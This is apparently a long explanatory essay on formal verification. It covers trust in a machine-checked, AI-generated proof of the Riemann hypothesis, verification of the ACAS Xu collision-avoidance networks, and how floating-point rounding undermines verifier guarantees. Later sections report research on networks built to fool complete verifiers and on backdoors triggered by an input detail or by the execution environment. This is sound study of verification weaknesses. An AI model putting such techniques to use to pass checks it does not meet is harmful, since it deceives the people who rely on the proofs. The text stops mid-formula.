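In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification could never do for programs what proof does for mathematics. Their paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, starts from how people come to believe theorems. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues. If they find it interesting, they read it, look for mistakes and retell it in their own words. Later, others simplify it, generalise it and use it in unrelated work, where a false theorem would eventually cause trouble. This process builds confidence in a theorem, but many published theorems never go through it because nobody cares enough to read them.

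De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a formal verification of a program would not go through this process. It would be long and tedious, and no one would discuss it over coffee or use its ideas elsewhere. A programmer who received the message "verified" would have nothing to read and would have to believe it.

The dozens of people who recompiled Alpöge's library cooperated in a way that resembles repeating an experiment more than reading a proof. Their work protects against a faulty computer, a corrupted download or a false report. It gives almost no protection against a bug in a checker such as nanoda, because everyone who runs the same version will get the same wrong answer.

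The process that De Millo and his colleagues described did take place, but mostly before November and mostly on things other than the proof itself. Experts had read Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis and used the surrounding theory. Programmers had tried to break Lean's kernel, argued about the July bug, fixed it and written competing checkers. Anyone who trusts the proof benefits from that scrutiny. This is efficient because people can reuse a well-tested checker for every new proof, whereas reading one proof carefully does little to establish the next.

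De Millo and his colleagues valued reuse highly, but Lean does not recheck a theorem's proof when a later proof uses the theorem, as Reid Barton explained in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020). A thousand Lean theorems that use the Riemann hypothesis would therefore provide no evidence about whether its proof is valid. New applications on paper would not add much either. Mathematicians have drawn conclusions from the hypothesis for more than a century without finding a contradiction, which was already strong evidence that it is true but is no evidence for this particular proof.

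A checker seems clearly better than readers at finding errors. Kempe's proof had a decade of interested readers and Hales's had 12 referees, yet both groups missed mistakes. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that "the computer is extraordinarily picky, way pickier than I am", according to Hindustan Times. De Millo and his colleagues were right that mathematicians usually come to believe theorems by talking and reading, but a theorem without such a history doesn't necessarily deserve less confidence. Their stronger point is that reading also gives people ideas they can use, which a checker's verdict cannot do.

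The verdict calls for caution because it rests on only a day's work. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that Oxford's James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, told the *New York Times* at the time of the announcement that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof. The head of the Kepler referees gave almost the same figure for Hales's proof after four years of reading. Both figures are general impressions and shouldn't carry much weight, but by the day after the announcement there was far better evidence for Alpöge's proof than the referees ever had for Hales's.

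### A priori knowledge from an opaque source

The philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey anticipated a case like this in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They start from Burge's view that people can gain a priori knowledge from a computer that carries out reasoning they understand. They think this holds for Appel and Haken's program, which automated steps that a person could follow in principle, but not for a large language model, because nobody understands how it arrives at its answers. If Claude had merely announced that the Riemann hypothesis is true, people would have had to rely on its record, as they would with a witness.

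But Duede and Davey argue that a priori knowledge is possible if the model's output goes to a proof checker that automates the way people check proofs, even though the model is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey. The justification comes from the checker, regardless of where the proof came from.

The last step of this argument fits the Riemann proof well. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as admitting to "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered" much of the mathematics around it. The case for the theorem depends on the files, and the checkers would have returned the same result if a random number generator had produced them. Alpöge's admission would be alarming if the case depended on his understanding instead.

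It is harder to say whether the checker is transparent enough. A person can learn the rules of Lean's logic and apply them to any single line of the proof, so in that sense the checker does automate human reasoning. But the program can depart from those rules, as it did in July when it left out a required check, and very few of the people who trust Lean have read its kernel. The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron reduce the problem, but they are also formal and few people have read them.

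A more serious difficulty comes from Burge's own condition that people are entitled to rely on a source only until they have a reason to doubt it. After the bugs of July and September, anyone who followed the news had a reason to doubt Lean's kernel. The joint statement addresses that doubt by reporting that several other programs gave the same answer and that dozens of people reproduced the files. If people need these observations to trust the result, their knowledge looks partly empirical.

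Duede and Davey could reply that evidence can remove a doubt without becoming part of the justification. Suppose someone tells a mathematician that her coffee contained a drug that makes people bad at arithmetic, and a test then shows that it didn't. She again knows her result through her own calculation, and the test isn't a step in it. This reply is reasonable for someone who has done the calculation, but it works less well here, because nobody has worked through the proof and users have only the checkers' output. The theorem is equally certain whether or not we call the knowledge a priori, but the case supports that label less clearly than it supports the weaker half of Duede and Davey's conclusion, that an opaque author is no obstacle to knowledge.

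### What the proof has taught so far

Some mathematicians are unimpressed by certainty alone. Eugenia Cheng wrote in *The Observer* that the AI-generated "proof" isn't mathematics, The Week reports. She compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. Maynard was "super excited" to have a solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced it, and in early December he noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia.

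The neuroscientist Zador complains more specifically in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares it to the way the chess computer Deep Blue won by searching more positions than any human could, though he warns that he isn't a mathematician. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March 2026 that the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Zador's comparison leaves out the second possibility. Root.cz says that Rubinstein's analysis reveals a surprising connection between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves, a type of curve that mathematicians usually study for other reasons. If that description holds up, the proof does contain something of the sort that Tao expected, but people have not yet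 absorbed it.

The opposing view is that mathematicians can establish that a theorem is true first and explain why later. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, agrees that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, but he expects mathematicians working together to turn this one into a readable text of fewer than 10,000 pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000, as HeadTopics reports from *Wired*. Verification makes this work less risky, because someone studying a manuscript of that length that hasn't been formally verified may spend a year on it and then find a fatal gap. Rubinstein could leave 13 hypotheses open and still have good reason to think the effort would be worthwhile.

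Publishing a long paper with the code does not guarantee that readers will understand the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release included 166 pages of ordinary text, and many mathematicians still complained that they learned little from it. Alpöge published no text at all, which looked less helpful, but nobody could mistake an unchecked paper for what Lean had verified. Mathematicians wrote their own explanations and marked the gaps.

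A proof doesn't always lead to a satisfying explanation, though. Half a century after Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem, it has a shorter proof and a formal one, but every known proof still relies on a computer to check hundreds of configurations, and nobody has found a short reason why four colours are enough. The Riemann proof has started more promisingly. Within five days its Lean code had shrunk by 99.6%, and within two weeks Holtz had offered an outline that a number theorist could read in an afternoon.

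## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

A neural network doesn't come with a statement to prove, so anyone who wants to prove something about one must first decide what to prove. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Programs have proved some simple statements about its networks, but none of these statements rules out a collision. In 2017 the proofs took a program days of computing, and by 2026 the best programs could settle each statement within two minutes.

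### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a large table that gives advice for each combination of sensor readings. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the certified computers on aircraft. Neural networks that approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes.

Two of the table's seven inputs are the previous advice and the time until the aircraft will no longer be safely separated in height. The engineers chose five values for the first and nine for the second, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. "Clear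 of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The others are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for networks.

### What a property says

A network of this kind consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total z through a function called ReLU:

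$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

A positive total passes through unchanged, and a negative one becomes 0. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units in six layers. If we fix which units are active (z positive) and which are inactive, every step is linear, so the scores are a linear function of the inputs. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, and in principle it could have as many as 2^300 pieces, or about 2 × 10^90.

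A property says that for every input in a certain region, the output meets a certain condition. Katz and colleagues published ten. The third says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, if

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960,$$

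then

$$y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\,y_{\text{weak right}},\,y_{\text{strong left}},\,y_{\text{strong right}}).$$

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, and θ is its direction in radians from straight ahead. ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, so a value near π means the two are flying in opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second, and both aircraft are flying at more than 650 miles per hour. The y's are the five scores.

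A verifier tries to prove such a property by looking for a violation, here an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

### A small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\quad z_2=x_1-x_2,\quad h_1=\max(0,z_1),\quad h_2=\max(0,z_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2.$$

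Suppose we want to prove that y is less than 2.5 for every input. With interval arithmetic, as in the Kepler proof, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because h₁ can be 2 only if x₂ is 1, while h₂ can be 2 only if x₂ is −1.

We can do better by splitting the problem according to whether each unit is active.

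1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, so y = h₂, which is at most 2.
2. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
3. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

Every input falls into at least one of these cases, so y is never more than 2 and the property holds. The first case needed no second split, and avoiding unnecessary splits makes larger networks manageable.

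A verifier is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer when given enough time. Interval arithmetic on its own is sound but incomplete, since it can't settle whether y stays below 2.5. Adding splits makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because there are only finitely many cases and each one is a linear problem. SobolBox, one of the tools described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), tests many inputs instead and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay well inside the limits. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

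### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues named their program Reluplex, after ReLU and the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs like those in the Kepler proof. Simplex starts with values that may break some of the conditions and corrects them one at a time. It can't handle ReLU directly because ReLU isn't linear. Simplex could be run separately on every combination of active and inactive units, but 300 units have far too many combinations to try.

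Reluplex instead treats the values of a unit before and after the ReLU as two separate variables, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule. For example, to check whether y can be 1 in the small network, Reluplex could start by setting every variable to 0. It then raises y to 1, and raises h₁ to 1 so that y = h₁ + h₂ still holds. Now h₁ is 1 but z₁ is 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex repairs this by raising z₁ to 1, then raises x₂ to 1 so that z₁ = x₁ + x₂ still holds. This makes z₂ equal to −1, which is consistent with h₂ = 0. All the conditions now hold, so the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 shows that y can be 1, and the search needed no splits.

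Sometimes the repairs repeat without reaching a solution. If Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. The limits in each case often determine the state of other units as well. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the state of all the others.

### Why some networks will always be hard

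Katz and colleagues also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a quick way to confirm a "yes". A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly.

Confirming a violation is easy, since anyone can run the network on the input and look at the result. For the other half, Katz and colleagues translate the formulas that SAT solvers deal with into questions about networks. They represent true as 1 and false as 0. A clause "a or b or c" becomes

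$$1-\max(0,\;1-(a+b+c)),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s gives a total of n.

This leaves a difficulty, because the inputs of a network can also take values in between. The four clauses that combine x or "not x" with y or "not y" have no solution, as the example of a SAT certificate showed, yet setting both variables to 0.5 would make all four expressions equal to 1. Katz and colleagues add an extra condition to exclude such values. For a very small number ε, they require

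$$\max(0,\,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,\,x-1+\varepsilon)$$

to lie between 0 and ε, and state that this forces x to be close to 0 or 1. It doesn't. At x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the condition holds. The theorem is still true, because requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 does the job. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is 0 only at the two ends. The slip is in an appendix and harmless, but it's another example of an error that survives in a short proof anyone can check.

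NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Heule's group solved the Pythagorean triples problem with a SAT solver even though SAT is NP-complete. But the theorem makes it unlikely that any verifier is sound, complete and fast on every network.

### Linear bounds with branching

The leading verifiers now mostly use a different method that combines the same kind of splitting with better bounds. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Linear bound propagation preserves this dependence by bounding each unit with a linear expression in the inputs instead of a number.

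In the small network, z₁ lies between −2 and 2. Over this range, the graph of max(0, z) lies on or below the straight line from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2, which is z/2 + 1. The same is true of z₂. Therefore

$$y\;\le\;\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\right)+\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\right)=x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

The two x₂ terms cancel, so the bound falls from 4 to 3. This would prove that y is less than 3.5 without splitting, but we still need the three cases to prove that y is less than 2.5. This procedure is called branch and bound. It computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem into parts and computes a bound for each.

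Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' description of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. The α refers to the choice of lines used as lower bounds on units' outputs. When a later layer multiplies a unit's output by a negative number, an upper bound on the result requires a lower bound on that output. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the unit's output, max(0, z), and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. A bad choice of slopes weakens the bound without making it false, so the search for good slopes doesn't have to be reliable.

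The β refers to multipliers that bring the conditions of each split, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, into the calculation. They serve the same purpose as the multiplier 1.42 in the Kepler proof example. The method is fast partly because graphics processors can calculate bounds for many cases at once. For smaller networks, the verifier can also use a general-purpose optimisation program.

### From days to two minutes

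Reluplex tested the ten properties on the networks to which they applied. The times below are totals over all the networks tested.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
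| 3 | If the intruder is ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 8 |
| 4 | If the intruder is ahead, moving away but slower, the advice is not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and comes from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7 | If the height difference is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out | – |
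| 8 | If the height difference is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear" | Violated by 1 | 11 |
| 9 | If the intruder is near, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear" | Proved for 1 | 6 |

For property 3, Reluplex needed about 52,000 splits across the 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, far fewer than 2^300. The violation of property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the table, and this discrepancy had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues said that retraining the network would address it.

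Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers of the time on eight easier questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours for each question. The best of the five answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

In the annual VNN-COMP competition, the organisers run every verifier on cloud computers that cost the same to hire. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 instances, because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In 2026, with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. Two researchers made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, and it came second overall. The three verifiers each proved the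 property in 139 cases and found a violation in 47. These violations may not all be faults, since some may be in networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out of a property.

Much of the improvement over Reluplex comes from combining splitting with bounding. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. Faster hardware also helped, so better algorithms don't account for all of the improvement.

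### Where verifiers still fail

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's entire main track, or about 94%. This figure depends heavily on which instances people submitted. Almost a third of them, 1,080, come from one benchmark about classifying sentences, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the weights and constants set by training), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

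The results are less impressive for image classifiers. The usual property is that changing the pixels of a particular picture, each by up to some tiny amount, never changes the network's answer. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort pictures into 100 classes, and 63.3% on a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. Both benchmarks are deliberately hard. The first excludes pictures that a basic version of the method could verify, and 18 of the 60 instances in the second were included because α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve them within 1,000 seconds.

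The second benchmark also shows that making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. All six networks in the benchmark were trained with methods designed to make verification easier. One of them has to give the same answer when pixels change by up to 8/255 of their full range. It classifies only 57.19% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answer as both correct and stable for 35.49%.

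A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to verify. The competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to vary, and the verifier has to split only on units whose state can change within that input region. Large regions are hard even for small networks. Reluplex could not settle property 7 because the property covers every distance, direction and speed that the network accepts.

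Verification also requires a precise description of the inputs that a property covers, which more computing power would not supply. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe "directly ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities, but nobody can describe "a picture of a pedestrian" as a set of limits on pixels. Properties of image networks therefore tend to cover small neighbourhoods of already labelled pictures and leave out the other pictures the network will receive.

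### Good advice and safe flight

Even for ACAS Xu, proving the properties is far from proving safety. Suppose the two aircraft in property 3 are at the same height. They approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet away they pass in less than a second. A strong turn in that time moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. The property ensures that the network advises a turn, but by then turning hardly helps. Whether the aircraft collide depends much more on the advice given several seconds earlier.

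The region is also small, at about one part in 40 million of all the inputs that a network accepts. This share is a crude measure, because a close head-on encounter matters more than most others, but it shows how much of the input space the property doesn't cover.

Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with earlier work on aircraft motion to check that following the network's advice prevents collisions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) also argues that a safety guarantee has to include how the aircraft move. Engineers call this kind of check closed-loop verification, because the network's advice changes the positions of the aircraft, which determine the next advice.

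We can prove that a closed loop is safe by induction. We look for a set of situations such that every encounter starts in the set, no situation in the set is a collision, and following the advice from any situation in the set until the next update leads to another situation in the set without a collision on the way. If such a set exists, no encounter ends in a collision, however long it lasts. The third condition depends on both the network and how the aircraft move, so a verifier for networks alone can't check it until someone has expressed the motion in a suitable form.

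In the cersyve benchmark, part of the 2026 competition, researchers did this for control tasks with two to six variables. They combined the equations of motion, the controller and a network that marks out the safe set into a single network. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding violations in the other six. The combined networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In a similar benchmark about a small drone, the equations of motion are themselves a neural network trained to approximate the real ones, so a proof there is about the approximation.

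*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs about the ACAS Xu network for 177 regions of inputs. In 125 of them the network never gives wrong advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain kinds of wrong advice. These results are meant to serve as assumptions in a separate proof about the whole system. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that there was still no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

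Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions, asking which situations could have led to a collision if the aircraft followed the advice, which situations could have led to those, and so on. To make this manageable, they rounded the situations to a grid. They found that the system was unsafe even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight.

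Real sensors are imperfect and real intruders turn, so assuming otherwise would have weakened a proof of safety. The same assumptions strengthen the finding that collisions can occur, because a system that fails in such easy conditions is unlikely to do better in harder ones. A collision in the rounded model could be an artefact of the rounding, but anyone can check this by simulating the same encounter with the original networks.

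*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids simulating the loop. Other researchers had already used a logic for moving systems to prove that an aircraft stays safe forever if its advice always stays within certain limits. The method therefore only has to check that the network's advice stays within these limits, which is a property of the network alone. The paper applies the method to networks from the same family of systems, apparently ones that advise climbing or descending, and finds unsafe advice in level flight after at least six kinds of previous advice. Each of these checks took about four to five and a half hours.

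This shows that properties of a single network can establish safety, provided that they come from a proof about the aircraft's motion. Katz and colleagues' ten properties came from engineers' expectations of sensible advice. Such properties can reveal faults, as property 8 did, but a network can satisfy them all and still steer an aircraft into a collision in situations that none of them covers.

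### A statement nobody wanted for itself

The four colour theorem states exactly what people had wanted to know since 1852. For ACAS Xu, the nearest equivalent would be that an aircraft following the advice never collides with another. This isn't yet a mathematical statement, and without further assumptions it is false, because a faster intruder that chases the aircraft can hit it whatever the advice. Proving it requires specifying how intruders behave, how accurate the sensors are and how quickly the aircraft responds. A proof can't show that any of these assumptions is true of real aircraft, or that the aircraft's computer calculates exactly what the proof assumes. Murray points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) that most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones.

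Even a network that matched the original table perfectly would not guarantee that collisions never happen. Engineers designed the method behind the table to balance making collisions less likely against keeping unnecessary alerts to a minimum.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violate it. Katz and colleagues explain that this turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The violations were real, but the engineers kept the networks and gave up the requirement. Mathematicians could not excuse a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis in this way, because a single nontrivial zero of the zeta function off the critical line would make the hypothesis false.

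## When a verified network runs in floating-point arithmetic

The proofs about ACAS Xu treat each network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of significant digits. The scores computed on an aircraft can therefore differ slightly from the scores in the proof. The difference is usually far too small to change the network's answer, but researchers have found verified networks where it does. They have also found verifiers that gave false proofs because of bugs in their code.

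### A sum with two answers

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for a network score of 1000 + 4 − 1000. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then subtracts 1000 and gets 0. If it computes 1000 − 1000 first and then adds 4, it gets 4, the exact answer. If the competing score is 2, the network picks a different class depending on the order of the sum.

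Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits (about 16 decimal digits). Near 10^20, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2,020 has no effect and the answer is 0. Computing 10^20 − 10^20 first and then adding 2,020 gives the correct answer, 2,020.

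Small numbers can cause rounding errors too, because most decimals have no exact binary form. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order of addition therefore changes the result of a test for whether the sum is greater than 0.6.

Every unit in a network adds up many products. In a network for small colour photographs, a unit in the first layer may add 3,072 of them. The order of addition depends on the software and the processor, since a graphics chip splits a long sum into parts and combines the results. Even ten numbers can be grouped in more than 34 million ways, and the rounded total may differ between them.

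Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. Katz and colleagues knew this when they wrote Reluplex but used floating-point arithmetic for speed. A verifier can bound its own rounding error with interval arithmetic, but that doesn't necessarily account for the network's rounding.

### Fooling a complete verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a question about a network into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on colour photographs. From each set, they took 32 pictures for which MIPVerify had proved that small changes to the pixels would not change the network's answer.

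They darkened each picture until MIPVerify could only just prove this, then searched for a slightly changed version that the running network classified differently. They repeated the search for five standard ways of running the network, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics chip. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that should not have existed according to MIPVerify's proof. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

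Jia and Rinard chose pictures at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of all its proofs are wrong. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses looser bounds. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. The looser bounds acted as a safety margin, although Jia and Rinard could still get a wrong proof from CROWN with a network designed for the purpose.

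Zombori and colleagues designed networks to fool MIPVerify. Each network took a single input between 0 and 1, and its answer changed within that range. MIPVerify reported that the answer stayed the same for all 8,500 combinations of settings they tried, with each of three solvers. Rounding had wiped out a large part of the calculation, so the network's real behaviour could be completely different from what the verifier reported. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, rounding only pushed a score across a boundary it was already close to.

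Zombori and colleagues also showed that someone could hide such a network inside an ordinary digit classifier. The modified classifier passes verification just as the original does, but a particular detail in a picture triggers whatever behaviour the designer wants. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, though the researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

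In 2025 Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that these failures can occur even when a verifier controls its own rounding. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output despite the verifier's own rounding, and practically sound if its bounds also contain the output that the deployed network computes. They proved that interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

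Suppose a verifier on the three-digit computer uses interval arithmetic to sum 1000, −1000 and 4, and subtracts first. It gets exactly 0, then exactly 4, so its interval is [4, 4]. This is correct for the exact sum, but a deployed network that adds first gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had also added first, it would have rounded 1004 outwards to [1000, 1010] and ended with [0, 10], which contains both answers. The interval is only guaranteed to contain the network's result if the verifier and the network perform the operations in the same order.

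Szász and his colleagues then built networks that behave differently depending on where they run, and these networks misled every verifier tested. Murray describes them as backdoors triggered by features of the execution environment, such as the order or precision of the operations, instead of by an input.

Someone has to design such a network, so we can't infer much from the result about how often ordinary networks go wrong. The result matters most when one party supplies a network and another relies on the proof. If a regulator approved networks because a verifier had passed them, a dishonest supplier would have a reason to exploit this gap.

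Rounding also complicates scoring at VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, even when every entrant is honest. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded a property's limits, as long as they stayed within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, so one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another earned points for a counterexample just outside the limits.

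Since 2026 a counterexample's input has had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise verifiers that claimed a proof. They say this makes the scoring reproducible, but admit that it "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" in borderline cases.

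### Verifiers with ordinary bugs

Anyone can test a counterexample that a verifier reports, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody knows of a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported that it had proved every property in a set about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No other entrant could find a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

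In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and right answers nearby, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong search programs failed to find. A verifier that "proves" a property that has one of these counterexamples must have a fault. They also included properties without planted counterexamples so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

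Three of the tested verifiers gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties on two of the networks in at least one mode. These networks contain a step that replaces each small block of values with its average. Both verifiers used the same library to calculate bounds, and its method was valid only for blocks that don't overlap, but the blocks in these networks do. The library's developers fixed the fault. Because the verifiers shared this library, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. Similarly, lean4lean shared the July bug with the Lean kernel, from which its code came.

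The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on three networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it worked with an outside solver, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could handle the two vision transformers in the test.

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every property is false, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). This makes scoring simple but weakens the test, because a developer who knows this can set a tool never to claim a proof on the benchmark.

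### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Murray's own remedy covers the network as it runs, at least under standard floating-point rules. It starts from a simple method for proving that small changes to an input don't change a classifier's answer. The margin is the gap between the winning score and a competing score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most Lε. If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5 and the answer stays the same.

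Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that makes this check and formally verified its code. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. But its soundness proof assumes that the network makes none either.

Murray looked for images that contradicted the certifier's certificates. For ordinary trained networks, he found contradictions only when the distance ε was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, he found none. This is reassuring, but the certifier would have issued the same certificates if the rounding errors had been large, because it does not account for them.

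To show this, Murray altered the digit network so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. For a similarly altered network for colour photographs, he found such images for 370 certificates, or 7.9%. His search could have missed others.

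A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem, because rounding can make a score jump however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant for the exact network and subtracts two allowances for rounding, one at the original input and one at the changed input:

$$\text{margin}-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{original}}-E_{\text{changed}}>0.$$

In the example above, allowances of 0.1 each give 2 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the certificate remains valid. If the allowances are 0.3 each, the result is −0.1 and the certifier issues no certificate.

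The allowances rest on a bound for sums that holds in any order, so there is no need to consider the millions of possible orders separately. Leaving aside a tiny term for numbers close to 0, a sum of n products has an error of at most

$$\left((1+u)^n-1\right)\times(\text{sum of the products' absolute sizes}),$$

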